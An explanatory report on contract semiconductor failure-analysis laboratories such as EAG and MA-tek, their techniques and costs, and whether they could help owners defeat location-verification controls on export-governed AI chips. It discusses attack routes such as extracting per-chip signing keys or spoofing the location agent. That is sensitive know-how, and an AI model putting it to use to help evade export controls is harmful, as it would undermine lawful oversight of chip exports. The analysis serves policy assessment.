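# Contract failure-analysis laboratories and the security of governed AI chips

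## What contract failure-analysis laboratories do and why they matter for governed chips

In the semiconductor industry, a contract laboratory is an independent firm that other companies pay to analyse chips. Its customers include chip designers, foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) and suppliers of materials and manufacturing equipment. Customers send in samples, and the laboratory's engineers open, image, probe and measure them, then report what they find.

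A large contract laboratory usually sells failure analysis, materials analysis and reliability analysis. Failure analysis finds where and why a chip fails, using electrical tests and then physical inspection. Materials analysis measures the structure and composition of a chip's layers, mostly by electron microscopy. Reliability analysis stresses chips with heat, voltage or time to see how long they last.

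The trade matters to AI policy because of a proposal to build controls into AI chips. These governed chips would have a mechanism that reports on or limits their use, such as a location check or a licence that the chip needs to run. An owner who wanted to defeat that mechanism by working on the silicon itself would need much the same instruments as a contract laboratory, and people who know how to use them.

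### One faulty chip, from customer to report

Suppose a company that designs AI chips gets one back from a data centre after a few months of use. The chip draws too much current and gives wrong answers when it warms up. The fault may lie in the design, the foundry's manufacturing, or the soldering of the chip to its board, and a different party pays in each case. The company sends the chip to a contract laboratory with its test records. If it wants a precise answer, it also sends some or all of the layout file, which maps every shape on every layer of the chip.

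The engineers begin with electrical tests. They apply voltages, compare the currents with those of a good chip, and try to make the failure happen again, because a fault they cannot reproduce is very hard to locate. Next they take X-ray and ultrasound images of the package, which sometimes reveal the cause, such as a cracked solder joint, without anyone touching the silicon. *Focused Ion Beam Imaging*, from the University of Maryland's electronics reliability centre, CALCE, gives the same order of electrical testing, non-destructive evaluation and destructive evaluation. Destructive steps come last because each one removes evidence.

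If the package looks sound, the engineers have to locate the fault inside the chip. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors or more, too many to inspect one by one, so engineers power the chip and look for a side effect of the fault, such as a spot warmer than its surroundings. They then use the chip's layout file to identify the wire or transistor at that spot. Without the file, they have only a position on an image and must do a good deal of guessing about what is there. The chip's designer can provide the file, but someone attacking another firm's chip normally doesn't have it.

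Engineers open the chip only at this stage, removing the packaging and then layers of the chip until they reach the suspect area. The difficulty depends on the process node, the label for a manufacturing generation, such as 5 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, which require finer instruments. One of the main instruments is the focused ion beam, which cuts or deposits material at nanometre scale. According to CALCE, an operator can use it to strip away selected layers of metal or insulator and reach what lies beneath, or to slice through buried circuitry and expose it from the side.

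In this example, an electron microscope image of the slice shows a gap in a copper wire. Materials analysis can identify what else is there, such as a trace of a contaminant. The laboratory reports the defect's location and probable cause, with images, and the designer takes the report to the foundry. The designer may then order reliability analysis on other chips from the same batch to learn whether they will fail too.

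By this point the sample is usually destroyed. This is acceptable to the designer, because a dead chip is useful only for what can be learned from it. But most of a failure-analysis laboratory's work doesn't help someone who wants to keep using the chip, unless the information gained from destroying one chip applies to others. Circuit edit is an exception. An engineer uses a focused ion beam to cut or add connections in a finished chip, normally to test a design fix, and the chip is supposed to work afterwards.

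### Why firms with their own laboratories send work out

Large foundries and the biggest chip designers have their own failure-analysis laboratories, but they also buy analysis from outside, most obviously because of cost. The best electron microscopes cost millions of dollars and need specialist operators and vibration-free rooms. A start-up with a single design cannot justify buying one, but a laboratory with hundreds of customers can keep it busy. EAG Laboratories is one of the largest laboratory groups. Its notice to chip start-ups, *EAG assists Global Semiconductor Alliance Incubation team* (2019), offers to fill customers' "capability and capital equipment gaps".

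Foundries can afford their own microscopes, but they probably use contract laboratories because their demand for analysis is uneven. A new process or a bad batch produces a large number of samples for a few weeks, and then demand falls. A foundry that equips its laboratory for the peak leaves expensive machines idle for much of the year, while one that equips it for an average month has a queue at the worst possible time. A contract laboratory serves many customers, whose peaks rarely coincide. Paying an outside laboratory to skip the queue is also worthwhile because each week of making defective wafers can cost a factory far more than the analysis.

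A laboratory's independence matters in financial disputes, because a designer and a foundry arguing over whose mistake ruined a batch have little reason to trust each other's laboratory. EAG Laboratories also sells litigation support to companies with patent claims over semiconductor products. Such patent work often involves opening a competitor's chip, so it is not unusual for a laboratory's customer to own a chip it didn't design.

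AI has added to the demand. Chen (2026), in *MAtek posts record May revenue*, reported that MA-tek, a Taiwanese contract laboratory, took in NT$544 million (about US$17 million) in May 2026, nearly 27% more than a year earlier and its third record month in a row. Management attributed the growth to outsourced materials and failure analysis for high-end AI chips and for customers moving to newer process nodes. This is the company's own explanation, but it seems plausible. If it is right, contract laboratories already handle advanced AI chips routinely, and the presence of one would not by itself raise suspicion.

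### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still move them there. In March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of these chips. An export licence governs the sale, but once the chips leave the first buyer's warehouse, the seller cannot easily tell where they went. Proposals for governed chips try to solve this problem.

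The Chip Security Act is the main legislative attempt. As introduced in the US Senate, it would have had the Secretary of Commerce require, within 180 days, that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The House version dates from 15 May 2025. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a 42–0 committee vote for an amended text on 26 March 2026.

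Representative Huizenga (2026) offered a later, much looser version of the requirement for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June. It would give the Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location check using signals to a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, or written confirmation by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. A chip subject only to on-site audits is not a governed chip in the sense used here, because the chip itself does not enforce any rules. The amendment also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

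Under Huizenga's text, the final rule could require firms to tell the Commerce Department when they have evidence that someone has tried to disable or spoof a mechanism. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary would assess possible improvements. That assessment must include an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms "at-scale". This is the right figure for questions about hired laboratories, because a method that works on one chip at great expense would not be enough for a smuggler, who needs one that works on thousands.

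As of early December 2026, the Act is close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed. Eastland's sources, describing private negotiations, said the measures had changed little. Congress had yet to publish the final text or vote on it, so the June wording is only a guide to the Act. Eastland's summary says the Commerce Department would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the Act still allows a choice between electronic checks and stock-taking.

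The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in a March 2026 letter. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment. Foster has an obvious interest in the claim, but Nvidia's conduct a few weeks later is more consistent with his account than with the association's letter.

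### Nvidia's location check

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips by the hour, to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that customers use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products" when US export officials audit them. By Nvidia's count, the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date, did not list the chip models and did not say what happens to a customer who declines.

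In May 2026 Nvidia published a technical account of the service. The customer installs a small program (an agent) on the computers that house the chips, and the agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. For the integrity check, the agent collects measurements of the chip's configuration, digitally signed with credentials held on the chip. A remote Nvidia service compares these measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This check, which engineers call attestation, works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper chips get only the monitoring.

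The May post does not explain how the service determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it uses server readings and communication delay. The delay puts an upper limit on distance because a signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 km in a millisecond. If a reply returns *t* milliseconds after the query was sent, its sender can be no more than about 100 × *t* km away. Indirect routes and waiting time in real networks make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News, citing figures that Tech Times took from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, which is mostly what export officials want to know.

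Fleet Intelligence only monitors chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, which covers the earlier opt-in version, reports that Nvidia could not switch off a chip even after finding it in China. A licence that stops an unauthorised chip from computing would be a stronger control, but neither Nvidia's tool nor the June text of the Act includes one.

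### When the owner is the adversary

Most security hardware protects its owner against outsiders, but the mechanism on a governed chip may restrain the owner. A bank card, for example, resists thieves, which both the cardholder and the bank want. The owner of a governed chip has physical possession of it, controls the building and the power supply, and can work on it without hurrying or avoiding guards. He can also send it to a laboratory. An invasive attack, which opens the chip's package and works on the silicon itself, starts from this kind of possession.

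Such an attacker may well want the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers. The delay measurement shows that something near the trusted server answered quickly, but only the signature shows which chip answered. If the owner could copy the key into an ordinary computer in a permitted country, that computer could answer the checks while the chip worked somewhere else.

Designers can limit the damage from key extraction by giving each chip its own secret key. If a whole product line shared one key, a single successful extraction would compromise every chip sold. With per-chip keys, an owner of 10,000 smuggled chips who relied on extraction would need 10,000 extractions, paying a laboratory for each one and risking the chip each time. Nvidia's post mentions "on-device certificates" without stating that each chip has its own key, but a system meant to identify individual chips would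 hardly work without per-chip keys.

The words "by itself" matter in that definition because a per-chip key stops an attacker from reusing a stolen secret, but not from taking one chip apart and finding a design flaw that every chip of that design shares. If software can exploit that flaw, he needs no more laboratory visits. Attackers may also be able to avoid the laboratory entirely, since the agent runs on a machine that the customer controls. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. An owner who can defeat the controls cheaply in software has no reason to pay for an ion beam, so physical attack becomes more attractive as designers close off the cheaper routes.

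Contract laboratories matter for governed chips to the extent that a chip's owner could hire one to attack it. China is the destination that worries US lawmakers most, so it is important to know how many of these laboratories work in mainland China, what they can do there, and which customers they refuse and on what grounds.

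## Eurofins EAG and the services a laboratory sells

EAG Laboratories, now part of the testing group Eurofins, publishes brochures on most of its services. They are a convenient way to learn what a customer can buy from a contract laboratory, but they are advertising, so they are more reliable about what an instrument does than about how often a difficult job succeeds.

The company started in materials analysis. According to EAG Laboratories' *About Us*, Charles Evans left the University of Illinois in 1978 and opened a laboratory in San Mateo, California, with a single instrument. The instrument detected trace impurities in silicon by firing ions at a surface and weighing the particles that came off. Chipmakers such as Intel became customers. The company added failure analysis later, largely through acquisitions. Its private-equity owners renamed it Evans Analytical Group in 2005 and two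 years later bought Accurel in Sunnyvale, which repaired circuits with focused ion beams, and MEFAS in Irvine, which sold electrical failure analysis and reliability tests.

Eurofins, until then mainly a bioanalytical testing group, completed its purchase of EAG in December 2017. Eurofins (2017) gave the price as $780 million and said EAG had over 1,000 employees and expected revenue of more than $220 million that year. When it signed the deal in September, Eurofins put EAG's size at 21 laboratories and about 4,000 customers. Eurofins has since added several more firms, including Nanolab Technologies in Silicon Valley and Fujitsu's former analysis laboratory in Japan. EAG claims more than 20 facilities, 2,500 instruments and 5,000 clients in its brochure *Advancing Innovation While Driving Down Costs* (2024).

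In the United States, Eurofins splits EAG between an engineering company and a materials company. As of July 2026, Eurofins listed four addresses for the engineering company, all in California (two in Santa Clara and one each in Sunnyvale and Irvine), and ten for the materials company, from San Diego to New Jersey. The engineering company offers failure analysis and circuit edit. According to EAG Laboratories, the former Nanolab site in Milpitas, California, also offers both. That site hosted a failure-analysis seminar with the instrument maker Thermo Fisher in June 2025. In Asia, EAG has sites in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Japan and Shanghai.

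### Delayering

In most finished chips, the transistors lie in the silicon beneath ten or more layers of metal wiring separated by insulator. An engineer who suspects a broken wire in the second layer has to remove everything above it without disturbing the wire. The engineer can do this mechanically, chemically or with an ion beam.

For mechanical removal, a technician presses the chip against a rotating pad with a fine abrasive and stops often to check progress under a microscope. Chemical removal uses liquids or reactive gases that dissolve one material much faster than the next. Both methods are cheap and can clear a whole chip at once. But EAG's *Advancing Semiconductor Failure Analysis* (2024) describes these traditional methods as "no longer viable" for newer generations of chips, which have thinner layers and smaller structures.

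The main difficulty is keeping the surface flat. Suppose a layer is 50 nm thick and the engineer wants to see a patch of it 200 micrometres wide. If the surface drops by 50 nm from one edge of the patch to the other, a tilt of about 0.014 degrees, one edge still shows the right layer while the other shows the layer below. Copper and insulator also wear away at different speeds, so an area crowded with wires tends to end up higher or lower than a sparse area beside it. The engineer then can't easily tell a missing wire from one that the polishing removed.

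EAG's alternative is a plasma focused ion beam. The instrument turns xenon gas into a plasma, draws a beam of ions from it and sweeps the beam over a chosen square, while an electron microscope in the same chamber lets the operator inspect each layer as it appears. *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, by Thermo Fisher employees Kirby and Gu, describes a 5 nm chip that an operator stripped from the tenth metal layer down to the contacts just above the transistors. The instrument recorded a small current through the sample stage. The current changed as the beam passed from one layer to the next, so the operator could count the layers and stop at the right one.

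EAG can use this method to expose a window of up to 200 by 200 micrometres, or 0.04 square millimetres. The silicon die of a large AI chip covers around 800 square millimetres, so a single window uncovers roughly one part in 20,000, and mapping an entire chip this way would be very slow. One window is enough for diagnosis because earlier tests have usually narrowed the fault to a much smaller spot, and an engineer with several suspected spots can open several windows.

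Once the layer is in view, the engineer can compare it with the layout file or with the same spot on a good chip. Voltage contrast may reveal a break that is too small to notice otherwise. Under an electron beam, a wire cut off from ground builds up charge, which makes it look brighter or darker than a wire whose charge can drain away. A wire that changes brightness partway along therefore probably has a break at that point.

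Beam damage also limits work on newer chips. Older instruments use gallium ions, which lodge in the material and can change how nearby transistors behave. Partly for this reason, EAG offers xenon, and it takes images at low voltage when it plans to measure the transistors afterwards. Some damage remains even when it is "minimized," as EAG's brochure puts it, and it matters more as transistors shrink.

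Packages are harder to open, too. Many AI chips put several dies side by side in one package, and some designs stack dies on top of each other, so a technician may have to remove one good die to reach another. Wiring will soon obstruct both sides of the die as well, because some of the newest manufacturing processes put the power wires on the back, beneath the transistors, instead of among the signal wires on the front. Kirby and Gu write that engineers used to find faults by looking through the bare silicon at the back with a laser, but back-side power wiring blocks the light, so they now have to remove layers before they can locate the fault. Thermo Fisher sells instruments for this work and has an interest in describing older ones as inadequate, but metal does block laser light.

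### Nanoprobing

An image does not always show why a transistor fails, because one that leaks current through its insulation can look the same as a working one beside it. To find the fault, an engineer removes the chip's layers down to the contacts and touches them with needles whose tips are a few tens of nanometres wide or less. The needles move inside an electron microscope so that the engineer can see where they land.

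*EAG's Nanoprobing Capabilities* (2024) describes equipment that has eight probes and works on structures smaller than 10 nm. It can also heat or cool the sample to between −20 and +150 °C, which helps with faults that appear only when a chip warms up. EAG's list of suitable samples includes transistors, memory cells, and eFuses, tiny links that a manufacturer blows to store settings permanently.

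The basic measurement on a transistor needs three probes, one each on the source and drain, between which current flows, and one on the gate, which controls the current. The engineer sets a gate voltage, raises the drain voltage step by step while recording the current, and repeats this at other gate voltages to produce a family of curves. If a transistor passes current when its gate should have shut it off, or too little when it should be fully on, its curves look different from those of its neighbours.

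Measuring a wire is harder than it sounds, because the contact between needle and metal has a resistance of its own. With two probes the engineer measures

R(measured) = R(wire) + R(contact 1) + R(contact 2),

and the contacts may account for most of the total. The remedy is to use four probes. Two of them pass a known current *I* along the wire and the other two measure the voltage *V* between two points on it. Hardly any current flows through the voltage probes, so their contacts barely affect the reading, and *V/I* gives the resistance of the wire between them.

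These measurements describe a component that the engineer has already chosen. If the fault lies along a wire that winds through several layers, the engineer first has to locate it, and EAG offers several kinds of current imaging for this. In each, the electron beam scans the surface point by point while a probe and an amplifier pick up the resulting current. The computer then draws an image in which the brightness of each point represents the current when the beam was there.

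The simplest version uses absorbed current. The engineer puts one probe on the suspect wire. When the beam strikes metal connected to the probe, electrons flow out through the probe and that point appears bright in the image. If the wire has a complete break, the bright line stops there, even if the break is too narrow to see in an ordinary image.

A wire that conducts badly but has not broken needs a probe at each end. Current entering at the beam's position then divides between two paths. If *R*₁ is the resistance from that position to the first probe and *R*₂ the resistance to the second, the first probe collects a share equal to

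*R*₂ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

On an intact wire, this share changes smoothly as the beam moves from one end to the other. At a bad joint between two layers, the resistance jumps over a short distance, and so does the brightness.

To find a short circuit, the engineer applies a voltage between two probes so that current leaks through the defect. The beam slightly warms whatever it touches, and warming the defect changes its resistance and therefore the leakage current. The short appears as a bright spot in the image. Another method detects the current that the beam generates at the junctions inside transistors and diodes, where built-in electric fields separate positive and negative charge. It helps engineers check whether a junction is where the designer put it.

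EAG recommended nanoprobing for chips below 28 nm in *Advanced Materials and Processes Pose Tough Challenges for Electronic Systems Failure Analysis* (2016). Today's AI chips are several generations beyond that. Node labels are not literal dimensions, but neighbouring wires in the lowest layers of a 5 nm process are about 30 nm apart, so a needle that drifts that far during a measurement lands on the wrong wire. Kirby and Gu argue that the most advanced nodes now need dedicated nanoprobing machines with automatic positioning, and a delayering instrument that stops at the contact layer without altering the transistors below.

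The next transistor design, gate-all-around, has several thin stacked channels with the gate wrapped around each. Needles on the normal contacts measure all the channels together. Kirby and Gu report that engineers have tested a single channel by cutting out a sliver of the chip and probing it from the side. This takes much more preparation per measurement.

EAG describes nanoprobing as non-destructive. That is fair for the needle contact but misleading for the whole job, because an engineer must first strip away the wiring, and the chip will not run again. The equipment accepts samples only up to 20 by 20 millimetres. The largest AI dies are bigger, so the engineer would have to cut a piece out.

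### Circuit edit

A customer buys circuit edit when the chip has to work afterwards. Suppose a designer finds a logic mistake in the first prototypes of a new chip. The foundry prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, so correcting the design means making new masks and waiting for new wafers. If the correction is wrong or incomplete, the designer pays and waits again. Circuit edit lets the designer try the correction on a few of the existing chips before ordering masks. It also gives the software team a working chip to write for in the meantime.

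The instrument uses a focused beam of gallium ions. The beam cuts by knocking atoms out of the surface, and it builds by breaking down a gas that leaves metal or insulator where the beam strikes. In *FIB Circuit Edit & Debug*, EAG gives the beam's resolution as 4 to 5 nm, but puts the accuracy of the finished work, which is what matters to a customer, at about 20 nm.

The operator also has to know where to cut, but the target is buried and a modern chip looks nearly uniform from above. The operator loads the designer's layout file into navigation software and aligns it with features visible on the chip. The software can then drive the beam to any coordinate in the file. EAG emphasises in *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) that the sample must have some visible features to align the file with, and notes that copper wiring makes this harder because its patterns show up less clearly. The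 file also shows the surrounding wires, so the operator can avoid cutting a working one on the way down.

Most high-performance chips are flip chips, in which the die is mounted face down and solder bumps connect its top metal layer directly to the package. This leaves the back of the silicon facing out. An operator could remove the die and work from the front, but the chip would no longer run, and the operator would have to get through many layers of wiring to reach the transistors. From the back, the operator thins the silicon and reaches the transistors and lowest wires first, with the chip still connected to its package.

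Thinning a die that is warped by a few micrometres can leave it too thick in one corner and ruin it in another. EAG's *Precision Meets Innovation* (2024) describes a computer-controlled milling machine that measures the remaining silicon as it mills and follows the curve of the die. One photograph shows an AI processor after EAG had thinned and polished the main die at its centre, with the surrounding parts left in place. EAG lists back-side circuit edit among the purposes of this kind of preparation. It does not say that this processor went on to have one, but the photograph shows that the laboratory prepares AI chips in the way that a back-side edit requires.

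Whether a new chip can be edited depends mainly on how small a hole the laboratory can make. In 2020 EAG gave its smallest hole as 0.1 by 0.1 micrometres, with a depth of up to 20 times the width, or 2 micrometres. A hole 100 nm across is wider than three of the most closely spaced wires in a 5 nm process. EAG says that even in most 20 nm and 28 nm designs it cannot make a hole small enough to reach the target directly. Its operators instead open a larger area and work in smaller windows inside it. They also choose the location carefully, because a signal usually travels some distance across a chip and may pass through a spot with more room around it.

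EAG's statements about the smallest process node it can edit are not quite consistent. Its service page offers edits at "28 nm, 20 nm and 14 nm", wording that EAG Laboratories still used in July 2026. In the 2020 note, EAG claims successful edits at 7 nm for customers in the research and development phase. Both can be true if 14 nm is routine and 7 nm is exceptional. A customer still developing a chip has the full layout and can choose the easiest of several places to make the change, so the claim is not evidence that an operator can reach any given wire on a finished 7 nm chip. Elsewhere in the group, Eurofins FQL's *LSI circuit correction*, from the former Fujitsu laboratory, offers edits only on much older technology, from 2 micrometres down to 28 nm.

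Thermo Fisher sells one circuit edit system for chips at 14 nm and above and a newer one, the Centrios HX, for chips below 7 nm. The main difference is that the Centrios HX has a weaker ion beam. An interview in Electronic Design gives its beam current as 0.33 picoamperes, compared with 1.2 for many existing instruments. The weaker beam delivers about two million ions a second, roughly a quarter of the rate of those instruments, so the operator can remove very thin layers with less harm to nearby transistors. It also removes material more slowly, which adds hours to the job.

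Power wiring on the back of the die may be a bigger obstacle than small dimensions, because it puts a layer of metal where the operator now goes in. The metal hides the features the operator would use to line up the layout file, and cutting a window through it could interrupt power to the circuits the designer wants to test. According to Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, laboratories will need a circuit edit instrument to open such windows just to find faults, and will have to do it without harming the chip's performance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still have their power wiring on the front, so this problem affects later generations. Stacking is a difficulty in some current products, because the operator can reach the back of only the top die in a stack.

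### The cost of a legitimate edit

A start-up might find that its prototype has one signal wired to the wrong place. The engineers want to cut a wire and connect the signal to a spare gate nearby. They send three chips because even good operators sometimes fail. If each chip takes eight hours, two for thinning and alignment and six under the beam, the job takes 24 hours.

Commercial laboratories mostly quote privately, but universities that rent out their instruments publish rates. The University of Illinois Chicago (2024) charges $178 an hour for its focused ion beam with staff assistance, and $105 for trained users who operate it themselves. At UC Santa Barbara, outside customers pay $255 an hour for a similar instrument, while users from the University of California pay $119. Santa Barbara's rate doesn't include an operator's time. As a guide to that cost, the University of Oregon's *Fiscal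 Year 2027 (July '26–June '27) Rates* list an extra $100.79 an hour for commercial customers who want a technician on several of its instruments.

At the Chicago rate the job costs 24 × $178 = $4,272, and at Santa Barbara's outside rate with Oregon's technician, 24 × $355.79, or about $8,540. These figures fit EAG's description of an edit as costing "hundreds or thousands of dollars" and taking "a matter of hours". Shipping, paperwork and the queue would probably stretch the turnaround to a week or so. However, the university instruments are general-purpose, and an edit on a leading-edge chip needs a more specialised machine and an operator with rarer skills. A price ten times the higher figure, about $85,000, would not be surprising.

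EAG compares this with $5 million to $10 million in wafer costs and six to eight weeks of processing. The trade magazine Electronic Design printed the same numbers in the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. The comparison also seems to have started with older chips, since EAG Laboratories' *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable* makes it for designs at "28nm and beyond". Masks and wafers for a current AI chip would probably cost more and take longer.

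The edit does not save the whole $5 million, because the start-up still has to order new masks once it knows that the fix works. What it avoids is the risk of paying for a wrong fix. If *p* is the chance that an untested correction fails, and testing on an edited chip would catch the failure, the edit is worth its price when

*p* × $5,000,000 > $8,540,

that is, when *p* is above about 0.17%. At the tenfold price the threshold is 1.7%. Few designers are that confident about an untested correction to a complicated chip, so the purchase makes sense even on pessimistic assumptions, and the weeks saved come on top.

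The calculation changes when a customer wants many edited chips. EAG advertises the ability to repeat an edit on hundreds of devices, although its 2016 white paper mentioned only "a handful or tens". EAG's *How FIB Circuit Edit can help during chip manufacturing shortages* reports that clients have used the service to rescue large numbers of chips they would otherwise have scrapped. Each chip must be edited separately, so even if practice cut the work to six hours a chip, 300 chips would occupy one machine day and night for 75 days. At the higher of the two university-based rates, each chip would cost about $2,100 to edit. A designer might accept that for early samples an important customer is waiting for, but not for ordinary chips that sell for $50.

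### The Shanghai laboratory

EAG launched its new Shanghai laboratory on 15 August 2019, according to BioPharm International (2019). The announcement, reproduced in Instrument Business Outlook's *EAG Laboratories Launches New Laboratory in China*, lists a high-end transmission electron microscope, two Helios dual-beam instruments, and a new machine of the kind Evans started the company with. A dual-beam instrument cuts with an ion beam and images with an electron beam. Laboratories mostly use it to cut slices thin enough for the transmission electron microscope.

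The laboratory probably still operates. In November 2025, EAG Laboratories' *Locations* page listed it at the same Minhang District address as in 2019, and EAG's company history still included it in September 2026, with no mention of a closure or sale. A web listing is weak evidence, since companies can be slow to remove old sites, but there is no evidence that the laboratory has closed.

The Shanghai laboratory is less likely to sell circuit edit or nanoprobing. The opening announcement mentions neither, although it lists about a dozen other techniques, including some that customers could get only through EAG's wider network. EAG called the operation Eurofins EAG Materials Science China, which places it in the materials business, whereas the American circuit edit work belongs to the engineering company. The laboratory could have bought more equipment since 2019, but EAG advertises circuit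 edit eagerly and would have had good reason to announce that Shanghai had added it.

A Helios can cut metal and, with the right gases, deposit it, so a skilled operator could probably use one to make a simple change on an older chip. The focused ion beam that UC Santa Barbara rents out is also a Helios. To change a modern flip chip, the operator would also need navigation software, a low-current beam and a way to thin the die from the back. A customer in Shanghai who wanted that work from EAG would most likely have to send the chip to California, to laboratories that advertise compliance with US arms-export rules.

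## MA-tek and the 2026 sale of its mainland Chinese laboratories

EAG has more than 20 sites, including one laboratory in mainland China. The mainland is the largest market for the Taiwanese firm MA-tek (Materials Analysis Technology). Customers headquartered there supplied 37% of MA-tek's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *閎康明年首季擬赴美設首座實驗室*, a November report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

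On 31 July 2026, MA-tek's board approved the sale of 80% of its mainland business to a group of Chinese investors. If the sale closes, the investors will get working laboratories with trained engineers, without having to import electron microscopes.

### How MA-tek grew

MA-tek opened in 2002 in the science park at Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. Like EAG, it started with materials analysis and later added failure and reliability analysis. It filed to go public in 2009, and its shares trade on the Taipei Exchange.

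In a profile for ISTFA 2023, an annual conference on chip testing and failure analysis, MA-tek claimed to have 16 laboratories worldwide and to handle more than 4,000 cases a month. It also mentioned a customer base of over 8,500 companies, but the wording is loose enough that this could be a target. The company called its approach a "mass production business model" and promised data within 24 hours.

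Judging by the profile, a typical case is small. At 4,000 cases a month, MA-tek would handle 48,000 a year, and its 2025 revenue of NT$5.545 billion would average about NT$116,000 (US$3,600) per case. The actual average is probably lower, because the number of cases has presumably grown since 2023. A laboratory that takes in well over a hundred cases a day and returns results the next day can't spend long looking into the background of each one.

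### Why AI chips raised its sales

MA-tek's revenue rose 8.51% in 2025. 聯合新聞網's *雲端服務供應商自研AI晶片加速 帶動閎康AI檢測商機* attributes most of the growth to cloud companies designing their own AI chips and to the development of advanced manufacturing processes. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have such chips, and the market research firm TrendForce estimates that the main cloud companies release a new generation every one to two years. Each generation needs new analysis before mass production, so a laboratory gains more from several companies with short design cycles than from one company selling many copies of the same chip.

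Revenue grew faster in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Ma-tek August revenue hits record, eyes U.S. FA, MA service in 2027*, reported revenue of NT$565 million for August, the sixth monthly record in a row, and NT$4.196 billion for the first eight months, up 17.66% from the same period in 2025. MA-tek told investors in November that its nine-month revenue was NT$4.765 billion, which implies about NT$569 million for September.

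Part of the increase came from burn-in, a reliability test in which engineers run chips hot and at raised voltage so that weak ones fail early. AI chips draw a lot of power, which makes the test more important and raises the requirements for the equipment. High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in an AI chip's package, also brought in work. 聯合新聞網's *閎康財報／前三季本業每股稅後純益9.33元* describes plans to have a foundry make the bottom die of each stack on a 3 nm process while a memory company makes the dies above it. The connections between the dies can contain voids, and the stack can warp because its materials expand at different rates as they warm. A failed connection can lead to a dispute between the foundry and the memory company, which brings work to independent laboratories.

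The evidence linking MA-tek's sales to 2 nm chips is much weaker than the evidence linking them to AI chips in general. At 2 nm, foundries are moving to gate-all-around transistors, which have more boundaries between materials and more places where a tiny defect can go unnoticed. The article attributes the link between this change and MA-tek's sales to institutional investors and gives no figure for the revenue it has brought. The link is plausible because harder samples take more microscope time and the laboratory can charge more for them.

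Hsieh Yung-fen, MA-tek's chair, says the company is well ahead of its peers at coating and slicing the holes in advanced memory, which can be up to 180 times as deep as they are wide. At that ratio, a hole 100 nm across would be 18 micrometres deep. Engineers coat its walls with an extremely thin film before they cut a slice for the electron microscope. Her claim to lead the field is a sales claim, but the work shows that MA-tek does some of the more difficult kinds of materials analysis.

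At the investor meeting on 20 November, Hsieh said that MA-tek was working with Tesla, Google, Cisco and Amazon, or going through their qualification process, and that she saw no sign of demand slowing. Revenue from American customers was NT$562 million in the first nine months, 43% more than a year earlier. These customers are a smaller group than the mainland customers but growing faster. They would probably be alarmed if a laboratory with MA-tek's name helped someone defeat the controls on an American AI chip.

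### The terms of the sale

MA-tek published the terms of the sale on the day of the board meeting. According to 聯合新聞網's *閎康宣布出售上海子公司80%股權 加速全球布局* (2026), which reproduces most of the statement, the company will sell 80% of MA-tek Technology Testing (Shanghai) for cash and keep 20%. The price values the whole subsidiary at about RMB 1.9 billion. The subsidiary offers reliability, failure, materials, surface and chemical analysis, and has laboratories and service points in Shanghai, Suzhou, Xiamen and Shenzhen. MA-tek did not specify which cities have full laboratories and which have only an office that collects samples.

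魏, a Taipei reporter for the financial news site 鉅亨網, put the price of the 80% stake at about RMB 1.52 billion, or NT$7.269 billion (roughly US$227 million). This is more than MA-tek's 2025 revenue. 魏 also expected MA-tek to reorganise its mainland sites and sell them together, so the deal probably covers everything it has there.

魏 gave the mainland's share of revenue and profit as "about 30% or more". MA-tek's later accounts allow a closer estimate for revenue. In November the company began to report its continuing business separately from the "discontinued" business that it is selling. The continuing business took in NT$3.383 billion from January to October, of which NT$338 million came in October. If the mainland subsidiary is the only discontinued business, its revenue for the first nine months was

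4.765 − (3.383 − 0.338) = NT$1.720 billion,

or 36% of the total. At that rate it would take in about NT$2.3 billion over a full year, and the buyers are paying about four times annual sales. There is no comparable way to check the profit figure.

The same figures show that MA-tek is selling a growing business. Nine-month revenue rose about 17% for the whole company and nearly 18% for its continuing operations, which implies growth of roughly 16% for the mainland subsidiary.

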